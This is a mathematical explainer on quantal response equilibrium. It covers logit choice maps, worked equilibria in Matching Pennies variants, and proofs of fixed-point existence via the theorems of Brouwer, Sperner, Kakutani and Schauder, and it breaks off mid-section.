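# Equilibria of noisy choice in games: why they exist and when they are stable

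## What is a perturbed choice map, and what does its fixed point describe?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a concept in game theory that describes players who respond to incentives imperfectly. They choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best one, and each player correctly expects how often the others will choose each action. Economists use QRE mainly to explain laboratory games, where subjects clearly respond to the money at stake but often depart from the predictions of standard theory.

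The perturbed choice map is a function that takes the probabilities with which people currently act, works out what each action is worth given those probabilities, and returns the probabilities with which noisy players would then choose. A QRE is a fixed point of this map, meaning a set of probabilities that the map returns unchanged. Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether play comes back to it after a disturbance, both depend on this map.

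### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) describes a game called Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. If the sides match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar; if they differ, player 1 pays player 2 a dollar. Whatever the players show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of definite actions can persist.

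Play can still settle down in a statistical sense. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities of the other players' actions, and a strategy with the highest expected payoff is a best response. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The only Nash equilibrium in Matching Pennies is for both players to show heads half the time. Every choice then earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. If one player showed one side more often, the other would have a single best response, and the first player would then want to change strategy.

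Osborne treats such an equilibrium as a steady state. It can describe a person who randomises at every play, or a large population in which half the people always show heads and the other half always show tails. An opponent faces the same odds against that person as against a random member of the population. John Nash defined the equilibrium in 1950, and *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the solution concept that game theorists now use by default.

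*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) studies a lopsided version of Matching Pennies that differs from the ordinary game in one payoff. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the 9 were a 1, this would be ordinary Matching Pennies. Goeree and colleagues call that entry X, so the table shows the case X = 9.

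Let p be the probability that Column plays Left and q the probability that Row plays Up. On average, Row earns 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 from Up and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p from Down, so Row's advantage from Up is 12p − 2. Column earns 1 − 2q on average from Left and 2q − 1 from Right, so Column's advantage from Left is 2 − 4q.

In the Nash equilibrium, both players must be indifferent between their actions. If Row strictly preferred one action, Row would play it for certain, Column would answer with the action that beats it, and Row would want to switch. Indifference requires 12p − 2 = 0 and 2 − 4q = 0, so p = 1/6 and q = 1/2. Oddly, Row's payoff of 9 affects only Column's behaviour. Row's probability has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game, so Row goes Up exactly half the time however large that payoff becomes.

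Nash equilibrium assumes that players best respond to their beliefs about others' behaviour and that those beliefs are correct. Friedman (2019) separates these two assumptions and considers both unrealistic in many contexts. QRE drops exact best response but keeps correct beliefs. Cognitive hierarchy theories, a rival family of models, instead assume that players respond optimally to mistaken beliefs.

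### Choosing with noise

A choice function is a rule that turns a player's expected payoffs into choice probabilities. The best response is a crude one, since it puts everything on the highest payoff and ignores the size of the gap. The usual noisy replacement is logit choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). With two actions this reduces to a formula in the difference between them:

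probability of the first action = L(λ × its payoff advantage), where L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The parameter λ is the precision. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot the curve for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. Both curves pass through one half when the payoffs are equal. When the first action is worth 1 more than the other, a player with λ = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time and a player with λ = 2 picks it 88% of the time. When it is worth 5 more, they pick it 73% and nearly 100% of the time, respectively. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and every action is equally likely. When λ is very large, choices are close to a best response.

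Under this formula, each extra unit of payoff advantage multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by exp(λ), about 1.65 when λ = 0.5. Mistakes that lose little payoff are therefore common and those that lose a lot are rare, which would not be so if players slipped with a fixed probability whatever the stakes. The meaning of λ also depends on the unit of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so whether a precision of 0.5 is high or low depends on the size of the payoffs in the table.

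### From probabilities to probabilities

In an individual decision, the payoffs are given, so logit choice is enough to determine the choice probabilities. In a game, each player's payoffs depend on the other players' choices, which are also noisy. The perturbed choice map, F, accounts for this in two steps.

Start with a profile x, a list of choice probabilities for every player. For each player i and each action a, compute uᵢ(a, x), the expected payoff of a when the others act with the probabilities in x. Then feed each player's expected payoffs into the choice function. With logit choice the probability that F assigns to player i's action a is

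exp(λ uᵢ(a, x)) / Σ exp(λ uᵢ(b, x)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The result is again a list of choice probabilities for every player, so F maps the set of profiles into itself. With n players and two actions each, one number per player is enough and the set is the box [0,1]ⁿ. With more actions it is a product of simplices, a simplex being the set of all ways to divide a total probability of one among a player's actions. Notation differs between authors. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* measures noise by μ, which stands for 1/λ, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) writes the same map with the letter τ.

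The construction is simplest in a game with one unknown. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 12 and the other player earns 0. Let c be the probability that a player cooperates. Cooperating earns 5 less than defecting if the other player cooperates and 4 less if the other defects, so its expected advantage is −(4 + c), and F(c) = L(−λ(4 + c)). At λ = 0.4, the equation c = F(c) has the solution c ≈ 0.16. Defecting always earns more, so the Nash probability of cooperating is zero, but noisy players still cooperate about one time in six. At λ = 4, the solution is practically zero.

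For the lopsided pennies game the map acts on pairs:

F(p, q) = ( L(λ(2 − 4q)), L(λ(12p − 2)) ).

Each player's new probability depends on the other's old one. Best response would not give a function of this kind, because Row's best response jumps from q = 0 to q = 1 as p passes 1/6, and every q is a best response at exactly p = 1/6. Logit choice replaces the jump with a smooth curve and gives a single q for each p.

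### What it means for a profile to be fixed

We can read the input of F as what players believe about one another and the output as what they then do. Suppose λ = 0.5 and both players believe that the other is choosing fifty-fifty. At q = 1/2, Column has no reason to prefer either side and plays Left half the time. At p = 1/2, Row sees an advantage of 4 from Up and plays it with probability L(2) ≈ 0.88. So F(1/2, 1/2) = (1/2, 0.88). Row's belief about Column is correct, but Column expects Up half the time when Row plays it about 88% of the time. A Column player who kept a tally would notice within a few dozen rounds and start to play Right more often.

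At a fixed point, x = F(x), players' noisy responses to the choice frequencies they expect produce those same frequencies. This is the definition of a quantal response equilibrium. As Goeree and colleagues put it in the primer, no opportunity for learning remains, even though players still make choices that are not the best available. Players also allow for one another's noise, so Row takes Column's errors into account, whereas a Nash player would assume that Column never errs.

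The model assumes that people forecast perfectly but make errors in their own choices. One defence of this assumption is repetition, because anyone who plays often enough can learn frequencies by counting, and counting does not make the next decision any more careful. In another reading, nobody makes mistakes. Each player's payoffs include a small private element, such as a passing taste or mood, that the other players cannot observe. Everyone chooses optimally given that element, and the choices look random from outside. For a player with two actions, the logit formula follows exactly when the private shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution. The mathematics of F is the same under either reading, so a good fit to data cannot by itself show which is true.

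### The fixed point at λ = 0.5

Setting λ = 0.5 in the pennies game gives two equations:

q = L(0.5 × (12p − 2)) = L(6p − 1)

p = L(0.5 × (2 − 4q)) = L(1 − 2q)

The two equations have no simple algebraic solution, but a calculator is enough to solve them. A guess of p = 0.36 gives q ≈ 0.761, and putting that into the equation for p gives 0.372, which is above the guess. A guess of p = 0.37 gives q ≈ 0.772, which in turn gives p ≈ 0.367, below the guess. The solution lies between the two guesses, at p ≈ 0.368 and q ≈ 0.770.

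| | Column plays Left (p) | Row plays Up (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| QRE at λ = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| No precision, λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the QRE, Up gives Row an expected payoff about 2.4 higher than Down does, but Row still plays Down 23% of the time. Right gives Column an expected payoff about 1.1 higher than Left does, and Column plays Left 37% of the time. The choice rule with λ = 0.5 produces these error rates for payoff gaps of those sizes.

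At the fixed point, noise has moved Column's probability of Left, p, towards one half, from 0.17 to 0.37. Row's probability of Up has moved away from one half, from 0.50 to 0.77, because Column's noise changes Row's incentives. Even if Row went Up every time, Left would give Column only 2 less than Right, and a Column player with λ = 0.5 would still choose it with probability L(−1) ≈ 0.27. So p is at least 0.27 at this precision, well above 1/6. Up gives Row 9 when Column plays Left, so at these values of p it is worth at least 1.2 more than Down, and Row favours it.

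The Nash equilibrium is not a fixed point of F at any finite precision λ. At p = 1/6 and q = 1/2 both players are indifferent, and indifferent logit players choose each action with probability 1/2, so F maps the Nash equilibrium to (1/2, 1/2). The fixed point approaches the Nash equilibrium as noise falls.

The two theories also give different, testable predictions about what happens when X changes. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's probability of Up is 1/2 for every X above −1. In a QRE, it rises with X, and Column's probability of Left falls. Goeree and colleagues prove this in the 2005 paper for a wide class of choice functions, including logit, and report that laboratory data from games of this type show the effect on Row. At X = 1, the ordinary game, the logit fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), the same as the Nash equilibrium, at every precision. The increase in Row's probability of Up from 0.50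 to 0.77 comes entirely from raising X from 1 to 9.

Noise can help both players. Row earns about 2.1 a round at the QRE, compared with 0.67 at the Nash equilibrium, and Column earns 0.14, compared with zero, because each gains when the other departs from best response.

A logit equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, with a bonus for the lower claimant and a penalty for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so the Nash equilibrium is at the smallest claim the rules permit. Goeree and colleagues report that for some sizes of bonus and penalty, the logit equilibrium puts nearly all its probability on the largest claims. Small errors by one player make high claims slightly more worthwhile for the other, whose higher claims in turn make high claims more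 worthwhile for the first.

### Where the idea came from

The noisy choice rule came from psychology before it was used in games. Experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Subjects were nearly always right when the difference was large and close to guessing when it was small. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* characterizes the rule by the axiom that, across all possible menus, the odds of picking one item over another don't depend on what else is available. When applied to payoffs, the rule cannot handle negative numbers, and its probabilities change when a constant is added to every payoff. Payoffs of 1 and 2 give the worse option a probability of 1/3, but adding 10 to each raises it to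 11/23, nearly one half, although nothing strategic has changed. Using exponentials of the payoffs as the strengths fixes both problems and gives logit choice.

In 1973 John Harsanyi used random payoffs to address a concern about mixed equilibria. In the pennies game at p = 1/6, Row is indifferent between Up and Down, so Row has no reason to choose Up exactly half the time. Harsanyi supposed that each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly and that only that player knows their current values. Each player then almost always has a strict preference and follows it. Harsanyi showed that, for almost every game, the resulting choice frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium as the fluctuations shrink to zero. QRE also uses random payoffs but does not shrink the fluctuations.

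Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, explicitly dropped the requirement that players best respond. He required only that the probability of using a strategy never fall as its expected payoff rises, and worked with a version in which probabilities increase linearly with payoffs. Under this linear rule, players can give zero probability to a sufficiently bad action, whereas logit players give every action positive probability.

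McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) gave the general definition and the name in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. "Quantal choice" is a statisticians' term for choice among separate options. They put the standard statistical models of it into games, with every player choosing noisily and expecting the others to do so too, and defined the equilibrium as a fixed point of that process. They proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, using the continuity of the map and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and fitted the logit version to data from a variety of experiments. Later authors have kept the definition. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) credits it to McKelvey and Palfrey and allows any choice function that is continuous, gives every action some probability and gives better actions higher probability.

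## Why must a fixed point exist?

The existence proof that McKelvey and Palfrey gave for QRE rests on a theorem that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912. Blume, in *Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, gives it in this general form:

If K is a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in n-dimensional space, and f is a continuous function that sends every point of K to a point of K, then f(x) = x for at least one x in K.

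A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A continuous function has no jumps, so nearby inputs give nearby outputs.

### One unknown

In one dimension the theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let f be a continuous function from [0,1] to itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero at some x in [0,1], and at that point f(x) = x. On a graph, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal y = x and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

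In the prisoner's dilemma with λ = 0.4, the map was F(c) = L(−0.4(4 + c)). Since F(0) ≈ 0.17 is above 0 and F(1) ≈ 0.12 is below 1, the curve must cross the diagonal in between. It does so at c ≈ 0.16.

The same argument covers the lopsided pennies game, even though it has two unknowns, p and q. At λ = 0.5 its fixed points solve q = L(6p − 1) and p = L(1 − 2q). Substituting for q leaves one equation, p = L(1 − 2L(6p − 1)). The right-hand side is about 0.61 at p = 0 and about 0.27 at p = 1, so it crosses the diagonal. This substitution works in every game with two players and two actions each, because each player's response depends only on the other player's probability.

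### More than one unknown

With a third player or a third action, the substitution generally fails, and the sign argument fails too. In one dimension, a continuous map that moves some points right and others left must leave some point where it is. In two dimensions, the arrow from each point to its image under f can turn from left to right as the point varies, without its length ever reaching zero. The proof has to show that the arrows cannot vary continuously over the whole set unless at least one has zero length.

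One standard proof uses Sperner's lemma, a counting result from 1928. Jiang and Leyton-Brown work through it in full in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*. The two-dimensional case shows the idea. For a player with three actions, the lists of probabilities (v₀, v₁, v₂) that sum to one form a triangle. Corner i is the point where action i has all the probability, so corner 0 is (1, 0, 0). We cut this triangle into many small triangles and label each of their corners v with 0, 1 or 2. The label may be any i for which vᵢ is positive and f does not increase it, so that fᵢ(v) ≤ vᵢ.

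Such a label always exists, because the coordinates of f(v) are probabilities that sum to one, and they would sum to more than one if f increased every positive coordinate of v. The rule also limits the labels on the boundary of the big triangle. Corner 0 has only one positive coordinate, so it gets label 0, and the other two corners get labels 1 and 2. Points on the edge between corners 0 and 1 have v₂ = 0, so they get label 0 or 1.

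By Sperner's lemma, any labelling with these boundary properties produces an odd number of small triangles with all three labels, and therefore at least one. To see why, we can think of the small triangles as rooms, and of every side with a 0 at one end and a 1 at the other as a door.

- A room with labels 0, 1 and 2 has exactly one door. A room with labels 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 has two, and any other room has none.
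- The outside of the big triangle has doors only along the edge between corners 0 and 1. Going along that edge, the labels start at 0 and end at 1, so they switch an odd number of times, and the number of outside doors is odd.
- Someone who enters by an outside door and keeps walking through the next door never faces a choice and never comes back to the same room, since no room has more than two doors. The walk must end either in a room with one door, which has all three labels, or back outside through a different door.

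Each walk that comes back outside uses two outside doors. The number of outside doors is odd, so an odd number of walks, and therefore at least one, end in a room with all three labels. In Jiang and Leyton-Brown's example, a triangle cut into 16 smaller ones, three of the four segments on the bottom edge are doors. One walk goes in by one door and out by another, and the walk through the third door ends in a room with all three labels. Other walks join any remaining rooms of this kind in pairs, so the total number is odd.

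We find the fixed point by making the small triangles smaller. A fully labelled triangle has one corner where f does not raise coordinate 0, one where it does not raise coordinate 1, and one where it does not raise coordinate 2. As the triangles shrink, these corners get closer together. Since the big triangle is closed and bounded, some sequence of the shrinking triangles converges to a single point z. Because f is continuous, all three conditions hold at z, so f raises none of its coordinates. The coordinates of z and of f(z) both sum to one, so f cannot lower any of them either, and f(z) = z.

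This is why a continuous map must have a fixed point. If f moved every point, it would have to move some points that are almost on top of one another in clearly different directions, which a continuous map cannot do. The same argument works in higher dimensions, with tetrahedra and their analogues in place of triangles. The outside doors are then the fully labelled pieces of one face, and their number is odd by the lemma for one dimension lower.

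Jiang and Leyton-Brown show that the fixed-point result for a triangle also holds for the box of choice probabilities. A square inside a triangle can be stretched outwards from a point in its interior, along straight rays, until it fills the triangle. The stretching and its reverse are both continuous, so any continuous map of the square into itself corresponds to a continuous map of the triangle into itself. The triangle's map has a fixed point, and undoing the stretching turns it into a fixed point of the square's map.

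### The perturbed choice map meets the conditions

We still need to check that F satisfies the hypotheses for a game with n players, two actions each and any finite λ. Here K is the box [0,1]ⁿ.

The box is nonempty, since it contains the profile in which everyone chooses fifty-fifty. It is bounded, because every probability lies between 0 and 1, and closed, because it includes the profiles in which some probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. It is convex, because any weighted average of two profiles is also a profile.

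F maps the box into itself, because the logit formula always returns a number between 0 and 1. F is also continuous, because both of its steps are. The first step computes expected payoffs, which are continuous expressions like 10p − 1 in the pennies game, with products such as pq when there are three players. The second step applies the logit formula, which takes exponentials, which are continuous, and divides by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero. By Brouwer's theorem, F therefore has a fixed point.

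With more actions, K is a product of simplices. For three players with three actions each, K is a product of three triangles and has six dimensions. The product is closed, bounded and convex because each simplex is, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* gives the whole proof in one short paragraph. Goeree and colleagues get the same result for any choice function that is continuous in payoffs and satisfies their other axioms.

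No step depends on how large λ is. At λ = 1000, Row's response in the pennies game rises from 1% to 99% as p changes by less than a thousandth around 1/6. The response is still continuous, so the theorem still applies.

The same reasoning shows that a symmetric game has a symmetric QRE when all players share one λ. The symmetric profiles form a closed convex set, and F maps that set into itself, so F has a fixed point there. This justifies solving the prisoner's dilemma with a single unknown c for both players. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, made the same argument for Nash equilibrium, using a different map.

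### Every fixed point is inside a smaller box

Logit choice sends the whole box into a smaller one. In the pennies game at λ = 0.5, Row's response is L(6p − 1), which rises from L(−1) ≈ 0.27 to L(5) ≈ 0.99 as p goes from 0 to 1. Column's response is L(1 − 2q), which falls from L(1) ≈ 0.73 to L(−1) ≈ 0.27 as q goes from 0 to 1. So every output has q between 0.27 and 0.99 and p between 0.27 and 0.73. A fixed point is its own output, so it must lie in this smaller box.

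A similar bound holds in any finite game. Suppose a player has m actions, and the payoffs of any two of them never differ by more than D. Then the player chooses each action with probability at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(λD)).

This is tiny when λD is large, but it is positive, so every logit fixed point lies in the interior of the box. Under Rosenthal's linear rule, which allows zero probabilities, a fixed point can lie on the edge.

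Applying F to the smaller box gives a still smaller one. If p is between 0.27 and 0.73, F gives a q between about 0.65 and 0.97. If q is between 0.27 and 0.99, F gives a p between about 0.27 and 0.61. Applying F again puts p between 0.28 and 0.43 and q between 0.65 and 0.94. This box contains the known solution at p ≈ 0.368 and q ≈ 0.770. In a game with several fixed points, every box contains all of them, so the boxes cannot shrink to a single point.

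### What happens without each condition

Each hypothesis of Brouwer's theorem rules out a simple counterexample.

| Condition removed | Map | Why no point is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | x → x/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, without its endpoints | Only 0 would be fixed, and 0 is not in the set |
| Bounded | x → x + 1 on the whole number line | Every point moves right |
| Convex | A quarter turn of a flat ring | Only the centre stays put, and it lies in the hole |
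| Maps into itself | x → x + 1 on [0,1] | The image is [1,2], and every point moves right |
| Continuous | Exact best response in the pennies game | Each player's response jumps past the point where the curves would have met |

The theorem fails for the ring because the ring has a hole, not because it is not convex. A crescent is not convex either, but one can stretch it continuously into a disc, so the theorem holds for it.

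The logit choice map F has a fixed point even though the box is open. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) gives a version of the theorem in which K need not be closed, provided that the map sends all of K into a closed and bounded part of K. F meets this condition because its outputs stay in the smaller box. The map x → x/2 on the open interval fails it because its outputs come arbitrarily close to the missing endpoint.

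Exact rationality violates the continuity condition. In the pennies game, suppose both players best respond and flip a coin when they are indifferent. Row switches from Down to Up as p passes 1/6, and Column switches from Left to Right as q passes 1/2. The resulting map has no fixed point. It sends (p, q) = (1, 1) to (0, 1), then to (0, 0), then to (1, 0), and back to (1, 1). The only candidate for a fixed point is the Nash equilibrium (1/6, 1/2), but both players are indifferent there, so their coin flips send play to (1/2, 1/2).

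Noise does not always make the map continuous. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025), players apply logit choice to a summary of their possible payoffs that need not be the average. When the summary puts some weight on the best or worst possible payoff, the map jumps. In the pennies game, Row's worst possible payoff from Up is −1 if Column plays Right with any positive probability, but 9 if that probability is zero. The paper replaces the map with a continuous one that has the same fixed points and applies Brouwer's theorem to that. This works because the jumps occur only at the edge of the box, where a logit fixed point cannot be. Best response in the pennies game, by contrast, jumps at p = 1/6, in the interior, where the equilibrium is.

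### How Nash dealt with the jump

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, avoided the problem by letting the map return a set instead of a point. In his terms, one profile "counters" another if every player's strategy in the first is a best response to the second. The map sends each profile to the set of profiles that counter it, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash then used Shizuo Kakutani's theorem for maps of this kind, and in a footnote he credited David Gale with suggesting it.

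Kakutani's theorem keeps Brouwer's conditions on K, requires the set attached to each point to be nonempty and convex, and replaces continuity with a closed graph. A closed graph means that if some profiles converge to P, and profiles that counter them converge to Q, then Q counters P. In the pennies game, Row's graph is a step at p = 1/6. Both levels of the step are best responses there, so by convexity every q between them is too, and the graph includes the vertical line that joins them. Column's graph is a similar step at q = 1/2, and the two graphs cross at (1/6, 1/2). If Row could choose only Up or Down, the vertical line would shrink to its two endpoints and the graphs would not meet.

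A year later, in *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash replaced this proof with one that uses only Brouwer's theorem, and called it a considerable improvement. He needed a continuous map of points to points whose fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria, and he constructed one. For each action a of player i, let φ be the amount by which a would beat the player's current average payoff, or zero if it would not. The new probability of a is

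(old probability + φ of a) / (1 + sum of φ over all of i's actions).

The map shifts probability toward actions that do better than average. In a Nash equilibrium every φ is zero, so the map leaves the profile unchanged. Conversely, suppose a profile is fixed. Among the actions that player i uses, at least one earns no more than i's average, so its φ is zero. If any of i's other actions had a positive φ, the denominator would exceed 1 and the action with zero φ would lose probability, which cannot happen at a fixed point. So every φ is zero, no player can gain by switching, and the profile is an equilibrium.

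Nash's map is a tool for the proof and doesn't describe how people play. Starting from (1/2, 1/2) in the pennies game, Up earns 4 and Row's average is 2, so φ = 2 and q moves to 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83. If the payoffs were ten times as large, q would move to about 0.98, so the size of the step depends on the payoff unit, but the fixed points do not. The proof for QRE needs no separate map, because the map that defines the equilibrium is already continuous. The two maps have different fixed points. For example, Nash's map moves the QRE at λ = 0.5, (0.37, 0.77), to about (0.26, 0.85).

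Blume's proof of Nash's theorem lies between the two. It uses a similar adjustment rule but adds a small constant, 1/n, to every action's weight, so each fixed point gives every action positive probability, as in a QRE. As n grows, some sequence of these fixed points converges, and Blume shows that the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

### Infinitely many types or actions

Players often know something that others don't, such as their own cost of acting. If this private information, the player's type, can take any value in an interval, a strategy is a function that gives a choice probability for every type, rather than a list of numbers. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, Friedman and Gonçalves (2023) study such games with two actions, where a QRE is a fixed point in a space of functions.

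In a space with infinitely many dimensions, Brouwer's conditions are not enough to guarantee a fixed point. The proof relied on finding a convergent sequence of small triangles, but a closed and bounded set of functions may contain sequences with no convergent subsequence. For example, let the choice probability alternate between 0 and 1 across n equal bands of types. As n grows, no subsequence of these strategies converges to a function.

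Schauder's theorem, from 1930, deals with this by requiring more of the map. K must still be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, and the map must be continuous and send K into a set in which every sequence has a convergent subsequence. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) pairs the theorem with a standard test for this last condition, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. The test requires the functions the map produces to share one bound on their size and one limit on how much they can change between nearby types.

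Logit choice meets both conditions in the volunteer's dilemma, one of Friedman and Gonçalves's examples. Each of two players can volunteer, at a private cost c that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If at least one volunteers, both get a benefit B between 1 and 2. Let m be the average probability that the other player volunteers. Volunteering has an expected advantage of B(1 − m) − c, so a logit player volunteers with probability L(λ(B(1 − m) − c)). This probability is never larger than 1, and its slope in c is never steeper than λ/4, whatever m is, so Schauder's theorem applies. The limit on steepness comes entirely from the noise. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone with a cost below B/(B + 1) volunteers and everyone above it abstains, so the probability of volunteering drops vertically from 1 to 0 at that cost.

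For this game, there is also a more direct proof that a fixed point exists. The other player's strategy matters only through its average m, and each m produces a new average, the integral of L(λ(B(1 − m) − c)) over all costs. This map from [0,1] to itself is continuous, so the one-dimensional argument shows that it has a fixed point. With B = 1.5 and λ = 5, the fixed point is m ≈ 0.593, just below the Nash value of 0.6. For the general class of games, where no single number summarises the other players' strategies, Friedman and Gonçalves use Schauder's theorem.

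When players choose from a continuum of actions, such as bids in an auction, a logit equilibrium is a probability density over actions. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) defines it as a fixed point of a smoothed best response and relies on earlier proofs that one exists. In some games the density solves a differential equation that can be studied directly. Friedman and Gonçalves report that Anderson, Goeree and Holt used this approach in 2002 to prove existence and uniqueness for auction-like games, in which a player's payoff depends on who chooses the higher number.

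QRE has no clear definition when a single action is a whole function, such as a plan for what to do at every possible type, because QRE requires a positive probability or density for every action. Friedman and Gonçalves avoid this problem by treating each type as a separate decision maker who chooses between two actions.

The corresponding theorem for exact best response, given in Blume's notes, is that a game with finitely many players, closed and bounded action sets and continuous payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. I. L. Glicksberg proved it in 1952 by generalising Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

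### What the theorem leaves open

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but sets no upper limit. The identity map, which leaves every point of the box in place, satisfies all the theorem's conditions, and every point is fixed. When there is little noise, a game in which two players want to match each other has three fixed points.

The theorem also gives no information about where in K a fixed point lies. The bounds on p and q in the pennies game came from the logit formula. The Sperner argument leads to a fully labelled triangle, and if the triangle is small enough, f hardly moves its points. But those points can still be far from any fixed point. The final step of the proof uses a convergent sequence of these triangles and gives no rule for finding it.

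The theorem also doesn't describe how players reach a fixed point. If both players in the pennies game at λ = 10 respond each period to the other's previous probability, play that starts from (1, 1) goes almost exactly to (0, 1), then (0, 0), then (1, 0), and back to (1, 1), just as it did under exact best response. F has a fixed point at this precision too, with both probabilities well inside the box, but these players never get near it.

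## Which choice rules does the proof cover, and what does it leave unsaid?

The existence proof uses only one property of the choice function, that probabilities vary continuously with payoffs. Logit choice has this property, but so do many other rules, including some that make players behave absurdly. Economists usually derive noisy choice either by adding random shocks to payoffs or by penalizing precise choices.

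### Random shocks to payoffs

In the shock model, a player has expected payoffs u₁, …, uₘ from m actions. Each action j also brings a private random payoff εⱼ, and the player picks the action with the highest total, uⱼ + εⱼ.

Logit choice is the case in which the shocks are independent and each one is below x with probability exp(−exp(−λx)), an extreme value distribution. To see why, suppose that the shock to action i equals x. Action i beats action j if εⱼ is below x + uᵢ − uⱼ, which has probability exp(−exp(−λx) exp(λ(uⱼ − uᵢ))). Multiplying these probabilities over all the rival actions and averaging over x gives

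∫ λ exp(−λx) exp(−S exp(−λx)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(λ(uⱼ − uᵢ)),

and the sum runs over all actions j, including i. This is the logit formula with its numerator and denominator both divided by exp(λuᵢ). Other distributions produce other rules. Normal shocks, for example, give the probit rule.

### A cost of choosing precisely

In the cost model, payoffs have no random part. The player directly chooses a list of probabilities y = (y₁, …, yₘ), earns the expected payoff Σ yⱼuⱼ, and pays a cost V(y). Logit choice results when the cost is

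V(y) = (1/λ) Σ yⱼ ln yⱼ.

The sum Σ yⱼ ln yⱼ is the negative of the entropy of y, which measures how evenly y spreads probability over the m actions. The penalty, (1/λ) Σ yⱼ ln yⱼ, is lowest when y is uniform and highest when y puts all the probability on one action, a difference of (ln m)/λ. At the best y, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise expected payoff minus the penalty, so uⱼ − (1/λ)(ln yⱼ + 1) is the same for every action. This makes yⱼ proportional to exp(λuⱼ).

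In the pennies game at λ = 0.5, Up is worth about 2.4 more than Down to Row at the QRE. Playing Up 77% of the time gains Row 0.65 over a coin flip and adds 0.31 in cost. Playing Up every time would gain 1.21 but add 1.39 in cost, which is worse for Row than the coin flip.

### Every smooth shock model is also a cost model

With two actions, it is easy to turn a shock model into a cost model. Let G(d) be the probability of choosing the first action when it is worth d more than the second. If choosing the first action with probability y has cost V(y), a player raises y until the slope of V equals d. To match the shock model, the slope of V at y must be the d for which G(d) = y, so we find V by inverting G and integrating. For logit, the slope is (1/λ) ln(y/(1 − y)), which integrates to the entropy cost. For Rosenthal's linear rule, the cost is quadratic. Its slope is finite even at y = 1, while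 the slope of the entropy cost grows without limit as y approaches 1, so the linear rule can give an action zero probability and logit cannot.

With more than two actions, a suitable cost function can't be found by inverting a single curve, and it is not obvious that one exists. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that one always does if the shocks have a density that is positive everywhere and the resulting choice function is continuously differentiable. The shocks may be correlated and may have different distributions for different actions.

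The proof starts from W(u), the average payoff, shock included, of a player who picks the best action. If uⱼ rises by a small amount, the player collects the rise whenever action j is the choice, so W rises at a rate equal to the probability of choosing j. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of W. W is also convex, since it is an average of maximums of linear functions. A convex surface never goes below its tangent planes and touches one at every point, so it equals the highest of them. If we write the tangent plane with slopes y as Σ yⱼuⱼ − V(y), then

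W(u) = the maximum over y of Σ yⱼuⱼ − V(y).

The right-hand side is the maximization problem in the cost model, with V as the cost. The plane that touches W at u attains the maximum there, and its slopes are the shock model's choice probabilities, so both models give the same choices. V is called the Legendre transform of W. For logit, W(u) = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λuⱼ), and V is the entropy cost.

Choice frequencies therefore cannot show whether a person has changing moods or finds precision costly.

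### How probabilities respond to payoffs

The derivative of a choice function is a square matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the probability of action i changes as the payoff of action j rises. In a smooth shock model, this matrix has three properties.

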